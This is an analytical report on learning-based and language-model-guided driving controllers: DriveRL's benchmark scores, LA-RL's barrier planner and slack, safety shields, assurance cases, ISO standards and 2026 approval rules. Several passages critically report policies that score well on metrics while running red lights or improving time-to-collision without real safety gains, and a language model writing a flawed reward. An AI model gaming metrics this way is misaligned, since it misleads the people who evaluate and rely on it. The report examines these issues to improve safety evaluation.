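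The policy trained this way, DriveRL, is called a *privileged teacher* because it receives information that a real car would have to infer from its sensors: the exact positions of up to 96 road users, the map and the state of the traffic lights. It learns by PPO from a hand-written reward. A collision subtracts 1 point, leaving the road subtracts about 2, and reaching the goal adds 0.5. Each step also adds a small bonus, the product of six scores for lane position, comfort, TTC and speed.

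DriveRL never imitates a human trajectory, but it still relies on human data for its routes. Its goals in training are points that the human driver reached later in the recording.

Reinforcement learning on camera images at this scale would take a great deal of computation because the simulator would have to render every view, so the team trained a second model, the *camera-only student*, to copy the teacher. For each of about 100,000 recorded moments, the teacher receives the exact scene and drives on for four seconds in simulation. The student receives the four camera images from the same moment, the car's motion and a navigation command, and learns to predict the teacher's path. It proposes 64 paths, and a separate part of the network picks the one with the highest predicted score.

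The teacher can also drive the same scene towards a different goal, whereas a recording contains only the path the human drove. These extra goals appear to matter more than any advantage the teacher has over human drivers. In an ablation on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from nuPlan's recordings, a student trained on human paths scored 93.9, one trained on the teacher's paths scored 93.6, and one trained on the teacher's paths with extra goals scored 94.4.

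Language has a small, indirect influence on the student, because the student's image encoder learned partly by matching the features of SigLIP2, a vision-language model. The teacher was not influenced by language in this way.

### What the 93.57 measures

The project's headline nuPlan score of 93.57 out of 100 is the teacher's; the team tested the camera-only student on other benchmarks. The teacher achieved this score with a search that runs while driving. At each step, the program simulates five steps ahead to compare the teacher's preferred action with 63 alternatives, and switches only if one is clearly better. Without the search, the teacher averaged 93.01.

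nuPlan scores each 15-second scenario on a weighted average of progress, time to collision (TTC), speed-limit compliance and comfort, in the ratio 5:5:4:2 given in *CaRL*. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, one at-fault collision with an object such as a cone halves this score, and worse collisions or leaving the drivable area reduce it to zero. *Driving is a Game* (2025) explains that covering less than 20% of the human driver's distance also reduces it to zero.

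A car that covers 90% of the human's distance, brakes uncomfortably and does everything else correctly scores (0.9 × 5 + 5 + 4 + 0)/16, or 84%. The TTC term is pass or fail, with the limit at 0.95 seconds, so a car that comes within one second of a collision scores the same on it as one that never comes within ten. *Towards learning-based planning* calls the scoring an initial proposal, tuned by hand, so the weights are as much a matter of judgment as those in a hand-written reward.

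DriveRL was compared with a replay of the human driver's own recorded path on three sets of scenarios, each in two modes. In the non-reactive mode, all other traffic also repeats its recording. In the reactive mode, most other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model instead.

| Scenario set | Human replay, non-reactive | DriveRL with search, non-reactive | Human replay, reactive | DriveRL with search, reactive |
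|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 (1,118 scenarios) | 93.53 | 95.54 | 80.32 | 94.53 |
| Test14-hard (272) | 85.96 | 91.13 | 68.80 | 89.15 |
| Test14-random (261) | 94.03 | 95.93 | 75.86 | 95.12 |

DriveRL outscores replayed human driving in all six comparisons, by an average of 10.5 points. Its average lead is 17.9 points in the reactive mode but only 3.0 in the non-reactive mode. In the reactive mode, traffic can behave differently from the traffic in the recording, and the replayed car cannot respond. If the vehicle ahead brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the replayed car drives into it, whereas the human driver would have braked. Most of DriveRL's lead therefore comes from the replayed car's inability to react.

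The non-reactive comparison is fairer, but it does not show that DriveRL is safer. The replay scores full points for progress because the benchmark measures progress against that same drive, so it must lose points on other criteria, such as speeding or uncomfortable braking. DriveRL was trained on a reward with many of the same criteria, while the human drivers were not trying to maximise a score.

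### Crashes and red lights behind a high average

DriveRL's own collision results are a more direct measure of safety. Without the search, its collision score on Val14 in non-reactive traffic was 98.75%, which means it had an at-fault collision in at least 14 scenarios over about 4.7 hours of driving, or one every 20 minutes. That rate would be unacceptable in a human driver, but the scenarios were selected, not sampled from ordinary driving, so it is not an estimate of DriveRL's crash rate on the road.

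An average also doesn't show how failures are distributed. A mean of 93.57 could come from every scenario scoring 93.57, or from 6.4% scoring zero and the rest scoring 100. *nuPlan-R* (2025), a revised version of the benchmark, therefore adds a success rate, the share of scenarios scoring above zero.

Running a red light does not lower the nuPlan score. In a smaller training setup, Xiaomi's team added a red-light penalty to the reward. The violation rate in scenes where the human driver had obeyed the signal fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but the nuPlan score also fell in all six comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. The published version of DriveRL does not include the penalty.

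The camera-only student beat human drivers for a similar reason. On NAVSIM, its best version scored 95.3 against their 94.8 because it made more progress (92.5 against 87.5). The human drivers had perfect scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and TTC, while the student scored 99.2, 99.4 and 97.3. The team shows scenes in which the human driver hesitates on an apparently clear road and the student drives on. Some of those drivers may have just been slow, but others may have seen a reason to wait. On HUGSIM, where the student's driving affects what happens next in scenes reconstructed from other datasets, it completed an average of 54.5% of the route.

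The Xiaomi team also ran DriveRL on a small fleet of real vehicles, with separate onboard systems to detect road users and map the road. They published a video of a drive along a crowded urban road, but no figures for distance driven or interventions.

### Flexibility and precision compared

DriveRL is far more precise. It made five decisions per second in training, while Astra typically issued one driving command every 12 seconds in its successful attempt. DriveRL also completed over a thousand test scenarios with few serious failures, whereas Astra completed one short course once. These results weaken the case for using language models to improve routine driving. DriveRL used no language guidance, yet it scored higher on Val14 than *CaRL*, a strong baseline with a simple reward. Most of the hybrids were tested in highway-env or CARLA, so their results can't be compared with these Val14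 scores.

Astra and Fable were more flexible than DriveRL. Both improved on an unfamiliar course without retraining, after reflecting on their own mistakes in words. Changing how DriveRL handled red lights required a new reward and another training run, which only halved the violations. DriveRL can head for a new destination without retraining, but it has no input for requests such as a gentler ride.

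Neither test covers the situations hybrids are meant for, in which something unfamiliar happens in fast traffic or a passenger asks for a change mid-drive. The cone course had no other road users, and the car stayed below 3 m/s. The nuPlan scenarios had plenty of traffic but no spoken requests, and the simulator described every road user to the policy in a form it had been trained on.

Neither team combined the two halves, although DriveRL's inputs would make this fairly simple. DriveRL steers towards two goal points, normally about 6 and 12 seconds ahead along the route, and a language model could choose them. At 25 m/s, the points are 150 m and 300 m away, and the car would travel about 120 m during Astra's typical delay. The nearer point would be almost useless by the time the language model's choice arrived, but the farther one would still be well ahead. When the team gave DriveRL only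 the farther point, its scores fell by just 0.8 to 2.2 points, so a slow language model might be able to direct it without much loss of precision.

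## A safety filter under a language-guided policy

A language model's mistake can affect the car's actions through a reward, a hint or a live command. In all three cases, a safety filter checks each action just before the car carries it out and replaces any action that breaks a safety condition. The check does not depend on where the action came from, so it works the same way whether the language model hallucinated or the policy itself misjudged the situation.

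*LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts such a check beneath a policy built on a language model, and has "safety guarantees" in its title. The policy is SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, small enough to decide in about 0.03 seconds. It receives a text prompt with the positions and speeds of the car and its neighbours, but it doesn't generate text. Instead, an added output layer gives a probability to each of three actions: change left, keep lane or change right. PPO trains only that layer and the language model's last layer, using highway-env.

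A planner then works out the steering and acceleration by searching for a motion that satisfies the safety condition. This does the same job as a filter, though it is not strictly one, because a filter replaces finished actions.

### Planning two seconds ahead

The planner uses model predictive control. At each step, it measures the current state and uses a model of the car to predict where different sequences of controls would take the car. It picks the lowest-cost sequence that satisfies the constraints, carries out only the first control, then measures again and starts over. LA-RL plans ten steps of 0.2 seconds, which cover 50 m at 25 m/s. Its cost function penalises jerky control and departures from a reference motion.

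The obvious constraint is a minimum distance from other vehicles. Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, point out that such a constraint has no effect until the planned motion could reach the obstacle, so the car reacts late. They use a control barrier function instead. This is a function h of the state that is zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it is not. Each step has to satisfy

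h(next) ≥ (1 − a)·h(now), with a between 0 and 1

If the car is 30 m behind a lorry and the required gap is 20 m, the margin h is 10 m. With a = 0.2, the margin can fall to no less than 8 m after one step, 6.4 m after two and 5.12 m after three. After n steps, it is at least (1 − a)ⁿ times its starting value. If the car starts with a margin of zero or more and meets the condition at every step, the margin therefore never becomes negative, and the car stays at least 20 m behind the lorry.

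The value of a determines how early the car has to react. If the car closes on the lorry at 5 m/s, it loses 1 m of margin per step. With a = 0.2, it can continue at that rate until the margin is down to 5 m. With the a = 0.8 used in LA-RL, it can continue until the margin is 1.25 m, although the planner can predict that point up to two seconds ahead. In a simulated test by Zeng and colleagues, a robot with a = 0.1 kept 1.48 m from an obstacle, and one with a = 0.5 kept 0.11 m.

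LA-RL requires a gap that grows with speed, and a second margin for the sideways distance to cars in the next lane. Shu and colleagues do not publish the distances used for either, so readers cannot calculate how much room the car keeps.

### When no plan satisfies the condition

If another car cuts in 15 m ahead at the same speed, the margin drops to −5 m. With a = 0.2, the condition requires a margin of at least −4 m after the next step. The gap would have to grow by 1 m in 0.2 seconds, but braking at 6 m/s² widens it by only 12 cm. The optimiser therefore has no solution, even though the gap is not shrinking.

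LA-RL avoids this problem with slack, an amount by which a plan may violate the safety condition in return for a penalty. Here, 88 cm of slack would be enough. Slack lets the planner keep producing plans, but it also turns the safety condition into one more weighted penalty, which the planner trades off against speed and comfort. The proof that h stays at or above zero requires the condition to hold without slack, so it no longer applies once the planner uses any. Shu and colleagues do not report how often the planner used slack.

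The tests of LA-RL used a three-lane highway, with 100 episodes of 60 seconds at each of three traffic densities. An episode succeeded if the car did not collide and the optimiser never failed.

| Method | Language model | Optimising planner | Success, low density | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | No | No | 67% | 24% | 7% |
| PPO | No | No | 60% | 12% | 5% |
| PPO with attention | No | No | 94% | 22% | 2% |
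| SO-DM | No | Yes, without slack | 32% | 3% | 0% |
| DRB-FSM | No | Yes, without slack | 29% | 10% | 2% |
| LA-RL | Yes | Yes, with slack | 100% | 98% | 84% |

LA-RL's lead in medium- and high-density traffic is far too large to be chance, but most people would not call its results a safety guarantee. In the densest traffic, 16 episodes failed, an average of at least one failure every 6.25 minutes of driving.

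### Planner or language model?

Shu and colleagues never tested the system without the language model or without the planner, so their results don't show how much each contributes. Two more rows in the table would help, one for an ordinary PPO network with the same planner and one for SmolLM2 without a planner.

The policy picks only a lane, while the planner controls the speed and does all the braking, which suggests that the planner was responsible for most of the system's performance. A policy that always answered "keep lane" would turn the system into adaptive cruise control, and testing it would show how many episodes the planner can complete alone.

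A planner alone is not enough, because the two systems whose planners lacked slack did worse than plain DQN in light traffic. Shu and colleagues say that those planners often braked too late or found no solution. The success criterion is harsh because it counts an optimiser failure the same as a crash, even though a real car could brake when the optimiser fails.

If the language model helped, the benefit should show in the lane changes. In light traffic, LA-RL averaged 3.9 lane changes and 1,322 m per episode. PPO with attention, the only other method with a similar success rate, almost never changed lane and covered 1,150 m. The extra distance is a real advantage, but DQN also changed lane nearly twice per episode without a language model. The prompt contains a fixed preference for active lane changes, and no experiment tested LA-RL's flexibility by changing that preference or adding a passenger's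 request.

A second set of tests used 30-second episodes on wider, busier roads. It included two altered versions of LA-RL and Hybrid-Driving, a system that combines a language model with a knowledge graph and driving rules:

| Version | 4 lanes, density 2.0 | 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 5 lanes, density 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LA-RL | 97.5% | 92.5% | 80% |
| With the simulator's default reward | 92.5% | 85% | 80% |
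| With a lower penalty on slack | 90% | 87.5% | 77.5% |
| Hybrid-Driving | 80% | 72.5% | 45% |

DiLu, in which a language model drives alone, reached 70% at best and 35% in the densest traffic. Neither of the competing systems has a barrier planner. This fits the idea that the planner matters most, but both systems also use different language models and no reinforcement learning.

Pooled over the three settings, LA-RL succeeded in 90% of episodes and the two altered versions in about 86% and 85%. Chance could produce gaps of that size, since each setting probably had 40 episodes, judging by the fact that every rate is a multiple of 2.5%. With the lower slack penalty, the car drove about 1 m/s faster and succeeded slightly less often, as expected. Shu and colleagues conclude that the slack mechanism is crucial for safety, but they would have to remove it altogether to show that.

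### Four conditions behind a guarantee

Even a barrier condition without slack protects the car only while four assumptions hold.

The safety filter depends on the vehicle moving as the model predicts. LA-RL's model calculates the car's path from its speed and steering angle, and leaves out tyre grip. If the planner is set to assume braking at 6 m/s², the predicted stopping distance from 25 m/s is 52 m. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the car needs 104 m.

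The safety filter depends on correct perception. Highway-env supplies exact positions, and Zeng and colleagues also assume perfect estimates. On a real road, a detector may miss a motorcyclist. The planner then calculates no margin for the motorcyclist and can steer into the space they occupy while satisfying every safety condition. A constant measurement error does less damage. If the sensors overestimate every gap by 6 m, a car meant to keep a 20 m gap keeps 14 m.

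A safety filter relies on other road users staying within assumed limits. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, 30 m apart, and the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead. A planner that assumes ordinary braking doesn't allow for this. Even if the car behind brakes at once, it needs 52 m to stop and hits the wreck at about 16 m/s.

Finally, the optimiser has to find a solution in time. LA-RL's decisions take a small fraction of its 0.2-second step on average, but the slowest ones could take much longer. If the optimiser overruns by three steps, the car travels 15 m on an old command.

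There may also be no solution. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed value of *a* ensures at best that a plan exists at the current step, and they leave open how to ensure that one will exist at the next. Suppose a car is doing 25 m/s, 45 m from a stopped lorry, and the required gap is zero for simplicity. A two-second plan of full braking covers 38 m and leaves 7 m to spare, so it meets every condition and the planner accepts it. But the car is still doing 13 m/s at the end of the plan and needs another 14 m to stop, so the crash was already unavoidable when the planner accepted the plan. LA-RL's speed-dependent gap makes such cases less likely, but the size of the reduction can't be calculated without the unpublished distances.

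*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) closes this gap with a filter that predicts what would happen if the car took the proposed action and every vehicle then braked as hard as possible along its route. The filter accepts the action only if all the margins stay at or above zero until the last vehicle has stopped. Full braking is then always a valid choice at the next step, so the filter always has a safe action available.

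The proof is sound, but it relies on strong assumptions. Every vehicle must cooperate and broadcast its position and route without delay, and the traffic must start in a state from which a collision is still avoidable. In simulations based on recorded roundabout traffic, with 1,264 vehicles and 115 km of driving, the filtered policies had no collisions and cut the median travel time by 14% compared with the human drivers. The simulator moves the cars with the same equations the filter uses to predict their motion, so this test could not have revealed errors in the vehicle model.

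### Formal rules and learned predictions

Shielding starts from rules, which need not concern distances. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always hold or what must happen next. They add an abstraction, which is a coarse model of everything the surroundings might do. A program treats the task as a game against the surroundings and finds every state from which the controller can keep obeying the rules forever, whatever the surroundings do. The shield blocks any action that might take the controller out of this set of states.

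One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow. Water can flow in at 2 litres per second, and an opened valve has to stay open for three seconds, so the shield prevents the valve from opening once the level is above 93 litres. A shield for a car could enforce rules that a distance margin does not express, such as never running a red light.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rules always hold and that the shield blocks an action only when it could lead to a violation. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as treating the policy as a black box. The proofs don't depend on how the policy works, so a developer could replace it with any language model and keep both. They do depend on the abstraction, because if a real road user does something it rules out, the construction counts the game as won and the shield no longer has to prevent violations.

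An accurate abstraction of traffic would also be enormous. The tank's game has 602 states. If each nearby vehicle had just 1,000 possible combinations of position and speed, four vehicles would have a trillion combinations. In the driving test by Alshiekh and colleagues, a car circled a block with walls but no other traffic. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

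SARAD, the DQN that explores with a language model's suggestions, uses a learned collision predictor, so it needs neither a vehicle model nor an abstraction. Its safety rules take over when the predicted risk passes a threshold. For the version with a language model as predictor, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on 20,000 examples from the last three frames before a collision and 20,000 from safe moments.

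Such a predictor might learn warning signs that nobody has written into a formula. However, Wu and colleagues publish no accuracy figure for it, and half of its training examples were dangerous, whereas very few moments in ordinary driving are. If it classified 95% of both dangerous and safe decisions correctly, and one decision in 200 were dangerous, then in 10,000 decisions it would catch about 47 of the 50 dangerous ones and raise about 500 false alarms. At one decision per second, the car would brake unnecessarily every 20 seconds on average. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more collisions.

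A developer can only establish an error rate for this kind of protection. If the predictor caught all 300 dangerous cases in a test, the developer could be 95% confident that its miss rate was below 1%, but only in traffic like that of the test. SARAD's abstract refers to guaranteeing the vehicle's safety, yet its cars still crashed often late in training. It is also unclear whether the predictor checks the DQN's own choices or only the language model's suggestions.

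### What a strict filter costs

A filter without slack can stop a car where a human would keep moving. If the filter requires 20 m clear ahead and behind, a 5 m car needs a 45 m gap to merge. Traffic travelling at 25 m/s with 1.5 seconds between cars leaves gaps of only 37.5 m, so the filter never permits the merge and the car stops at the end of the slip road. Stopping there is also dangerous, but the barrier function does not capture that danger because it measures only distances to other vehicles. The design of the filter affects how often this happens. Xu and colleagues found that the existing filters they tested either allowed collisions, lost their guarantee or braked fully far more often than their own.

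*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained under a filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. The theorem removes the worry that filtering spoils learning itself, but it does not help the car on the slip road, because the safety constraint itself rules out the merge.

The policy may also come to depend on being corrected. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to train a policy when a shield replaces its unsafe action. The first is to punish the proposed action, which discourages it but does not ensure that the final policy avoids it. The second is to give the proposed action the reward that the replacement earned, which leaves the policy no reason to stop proposing it. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) also warns that a policy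 may perform badly without the filter it trained with, much as LGDRL's student drove badly after too many takeovers by GPT-4o.

A policy's dependence on its safety filter is harmless as long as the filter works. If one of the filter's assumptions fails, the car is left with a policy that never had to avoid unsafe actions on its own. LA-RL may have this problem, since its policy does not control braking.

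One remedy, used by Xu and colleagues, is to penalize the policy in proportion to how much the filter changes its action, so that it learns to propose actions that need no change. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy is trained on the consequences of each override and learns to avoid unnecessary ones.

*Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) drops the filter and uses the barrier condition as a reward, because online filtering becomes hard to compute when many vehicles interact. In later tests by Xu and colleagues, policies trained with a one-step barrier reward had 0.71 collisions per km when driving without a filter, hardly better than the 0.86 for policies trained with a penalty for short times to collision. A reward that looked ahead until every vehicle had stopped cut the rate to 0.05 on the road layout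 used in training, but all of the policies crashed on a layout they had not seen.

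## What would show that a hybrid controller is safe enough for the road

A safety filter's guarantee holds only if the brakes, sensors and other drivers behave as its designers assumed, which no proof can establish. Carmakers handle such questions in an assurance case (or safety case), a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UN rules on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, require manufacturers to submit one made up of claims, arguments and evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The papers on hybrid controllers mostly report success rates, which would be only one piece of evidence in such a case.

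### One car, two versions

A hypothetical car drives itself on motorways in dry daylight, with nobody watching the road. A policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses the meta-actions, and a filter checks them. In the training-only version, a language model wrote the reward function but is not used in the finished car. In the onboard version, a language model also turns passengers' requests into a target lane for the policy, as in Xu and colleagues' fast-slow system.

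When the language model is used only in training, its mistakes reach the road only through the policy, so engineers have to catch them by testing the policy. *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving*, an August 2026 paper, describes an example from a policy trained to steer round curves in CARLA. Given a summary of the driving, GPT-5.2 recommended changes to the reward, including new penalties for jerky steering and a steeper one for drifting off centre. According to GPT-5.2's next evaluation, the policy lost all of its earlier successes after these changes because the penalties outweighed the rest of the reward.

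Two further revisions capped the penalties and rewarded progress only while the car followed the curve well. Over the last 200 training episodes, the final policy's median lane error was 0.063, compared with 0.078 for the original. The team could catch the bad advice because the car stopped making progress. The same tests would probably miss a reward that causes one extra crash in 10,000 hours.

In the onboard version, the language model is a component of the car, so its developers also have to deal with delays, faults, updates and misuse while driving. An outline of the assurance case might look like this:

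| Claim | Version | Evidence that would support it | Gap in published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy avoids collisions on the motorways it is meant for | Both | Tests of one fixed policy in simulation, on a track and on the road | Many tests have 100 episodes or fewer per setting, all simulated |
| Simulated results carry over to the road | Both | The same manoeuvres in the simulator and on a track, with the differences measured | Few hybrids have run on a real car, and TeLL-Drive's trials used simulated traffic |
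| The language model's mistakes in training left no dangerous habits | Both | Saved prompts, answers and reward code, tests aimed at every fault found in them, and repeated training runs | Few teams measured how often their language model was wrong |
| A late, missing or garbled answer does no harm | Onboard | Trials with answers delayed, cut off or replaced by nonsense | Published timings are usually averages, which hide the slowest answers |
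| A wrong instruction does not cause a crash | Onboard | Every possible target lane, given at the worst moment of each scenario | Refusing an instruction can also be dangerous |
| Passengers cannot talk the car into danger | Onboard | Attempts by people who are trying to do so | Qu and colleagues' test had only 23 unsafe commands |
| The car on the road is the one that passed the tests | Both | Fixed, identified versions of every part that affects the driving | A supplier may change a language model that runs on its own servers |

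The claim about late and missing answers is the easiest to design for. Each instruction can have an expiry time, such as five seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 150 m. When the instruction expires, the policy keeps driving without one. Engineers can then test driving without the language model as thoroughly as any other ordinary condition.

There is also a legal reason for this design. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a fully automated vehicle must respond safely to minor faults, but a fault that prevents it from driving must trigger a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, a stop in the safest possible place. If the policy cannot drive without the language model, the vehicle must make this stop whenever it loses the connection, even on a motorway. HCRMP's policy might have this problem, since its success rate fell by 29 percentage points without its scene labels.

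The same regulation requires a way for passengers to request such a stop. A button would be better than speech, because the language model may be the part that has failed.

### Four standards for four kinds of mistake

Four industry standards deal with different causes of failure. Suppose the onboard version drives into an overturned lorry. A fault in the car's computer may have corrupted the braking command. Or everything may have worked as designed, but the camera system did not recognise a lorry from that angle. The training data may have contained no overturned lorries, or nobody may have asked whether the tests covered them.

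ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as the corrupted command. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily a driver could prevent the harm. The three ratings determine an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), from A to D. Level D applies when deaths are possible, the situation is common and most drivers could not prevent the harm. Many braking and steering hazards in a driverless car are rated D because nobody is at the wheel to step in.

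The standard also covers development tools, so it is relevant to the training-only version. Engineers have to judge whether a faulty tool could introduce or hide an error, and how likely they would be to notice. The less likely they are to notice, the more evidence they need that the tool is reliable. A language model that writes rewards can introduce errors that are hard to notice. In REvolve, it wrote a reward that penalised waiting and crashing equally, and a search guided by human raters selected that reward as the best. Nobody can show that a general-purpose language model never makes such errors, so it is more practical to make them easier to detect, for example by calculating the total reward for a long wait behind a stopped lorry.

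ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur without a malfunction, such as failing to recognise a lorry, and that result from design limits or foreseeable misuse. Developers classify driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones. Hallucinations fall under this standard, since a language model that wrongly reports a clear lane is working as built. The European Commission's regulation calls the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions "functional safety" and its absence in a system without faults "operational safety", and it requires manufacturers to demonstrate both.

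ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both ideas to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. (A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.) Developers who follow it have to derive safety requirements for the AI component and show that the data suit them. If a data set contained no overturned lorries, for example, they would have to explain why it was good enough. They also have to argue from evidence that the component meets the requirements, and keep monitoring it in use.

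UL 4600, from the American organisation UL Standards & Engagement, covers the safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. It lists many topics that the case has to address, and calls for independent assessment and for measurements in service that could reveal a false assumption. It sets no pass mark for driving performance, so a developer can follow it with any kind of controller but has to justify every target.

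### A veto labelled ASIL D

In *Multi-Agent Orchestration*, four programs called agents run in parallel on the car, and an arbiter combines their recommendations. One of them, the Safety Agent, can force the car to stop through what the paper calls a "deterministic ASIL-D-compliant veto". The language models are used only in development.

A deterministic veto always gives the same output for the same input, so it will fail to stop the car whenever the object detector misses a pedestrian. All four agents use the same description of the scene, which comes partly from a learned detector, so one missed pedestrian can mislead all of them.

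Engineers assign an ASIL to each safety requirement, such as braking for any obstacle in the lane, and every part needed to meet that requirement inherits the level, including sensors, computer and brakes. They may split a level D requirement between two channels at lower levels, but only if no single cause can disable both. For level D, the standard calls for the most rigorous development methods and the most independent reviews. Its suggested hardware targets include detecting or controlling at least 99% of the faults that could cause the hazard on their own, and fewer than one dangerous random failure per 100 million hours.

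*Multi-Agent Orchestration* describes no hazard analysis, hardware or independent review. The team says the safety requirements rest on assumptions drawn from a language model's recommendations and human review. The arbiter also uses ASIL letters as voting weights, a use that has no basis in ISO 26262. When all four agents are certain, the Safety Agent has a weight of 5.0 and the other three have a combined weight of 4.49. If the Safety Agent is only 80% confident and the others remain certain, its weight falls to 4.0 and they can outweigh it, even without the 30% bonus for agents that win a conflict. The veto is meant for such cases, but it works only above a confidence threshold that the paper does not give.

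The printed formulas also contain a mistake that a simple test should find. When the distance ahead falls below the emergency braking distance, the program raises the collision risk to at least 0.9, but it triggers a safe stop only when the risk is *above* 0.9. If the car is far too close to the vehicle in front and both are travelling at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite, so only the distance rule applies and the collision risk is exactly 0.9. With no other risk factors, the formula for overall risk then gives 0.45, which puts the car in "degraded operation" instead of stopping it. The code may differ from the paper, and the separate veto or one of about 100 driving rules might still stop the car.

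The experiments do not test any of this. They measure the curve-steering policy's lane error, smoothness and progress, but they do not test the veto.

Simulation could support part of an ASIL D claim. Engineers could check the logic on both sides of every threshold, remove or corrupt a sensor's data, delay messages, and confirm that the car brakes whenever it should. They would need the actual hardware, rather than CARLA, to learn how often the car's processor fails, whether it meets its deadlines when hot, and whether one electrical fault would disable both the policy and the veto.

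### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car has a probability p of failing in each test, and the tests are independent. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. A hundred episodes without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, and a thousand with a rate of up to 0.3%. One failure in a hundred episodes raises the limit to about 4.7%. Qu and colleagues' system blocked all 23 unsafe commands in their test, which is consistent with missing up to 12% of such commands.

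The bound is far too low when the tests resemble one another. If 100 episodes are ten variations on each of ten scenes, and the car always passes or fails all ten variations together, there are only ten independent tests and the bound is 26%. The bound applies only to the trained policy that was tested, on the kind of roads used in the test. A second policy trained in the same way needs its own tests, and results from light traffic do not apply to heavy traffic.

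In the United States, about 1.2 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, according to official estimates. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car's death rate is no higher, its developer would need 250 million miles (3/0.000000012) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take more than 11 years to cover that distance. In Great Britain, where the rate is roughly 5 deaths per billion miles, the developer would need 600 million miles without a death.

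A car with half the American road death rate would probably still fail this test. It would cause an average of 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles, and would have only a 22% chance of causing none.

Simulation can reduce the mileage by concentrating on dangerous moments. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 1,000 miles, and the automated car handles 30,000 simulated cut-ins without a crash. Its failure rate per cut-in is then below 1 in 10,000, so it should crash this way less than once every 10 million miles. The calculation is valid only if the simulated cut-ins are as varied and difficult as real ones, and if the simulated car senses and brakes like the real one. This is why the UN rules require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

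Developers can also count near misses, which are far more common than deaths. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large set of American driving recordings, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. In the study, a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving 88% of the time when judged by following distance and 83% when judged by time to collision (TTC). Measurements like these could give early warning that a car's driving is getting worse. They cannot replace crash data, especially for a learned policy whose reward includes TTC, because the policy may have learned to improve TTC without a matching gain in safety.

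### Approval rules in December 2026

The UN adopted two regulations in June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a different but overlapping group, including the United States and China, whose members are expected to incorporate it into their own laws.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* also expected January 2027, although UN News had reported in June that the rules would probably take effect within about a month.

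Both sets of rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers also have to fit a recorder for safety-relevant data and show that the car drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. This approach suits hybrids, because no fixed test could cover everything a passenger might say, but it depends heavily on how well the authorities can judge a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan has pointed out that when a single AI model does the whole driving task, the model is hard to inspect, its behaviour is hard to reproduce and the cause of an accident is hard to trace. A working group that starts on 7 December 2026 will consider such systems, with proposals due by January 2029.

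Since 2022, the European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and for automated valet parking. Under these rules, "unreasonable risk" means a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable service, and the manufacturer must set acceptance criteria that reflect this. The rules limited registrations to 1,500 per vehicle type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared the way for lifting that limit for valet parking at up to 30 km/h. The imagined motorway car could get approval only for a defined area or route and in small numbers.

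The EU definitions also affect how the law would treat the onboard language model. Choosing a destination or waypoint is outside the driving task, while choosing a lane or deciding to overtake is part of it. A language model that outputs a lane number is therefore part of the driving system and has to meet its safety requirements, but one that picks a restaurant is outside that system. A goal point 100 m ahead is harder to classify because it is called a waypoint but can determine the lane.

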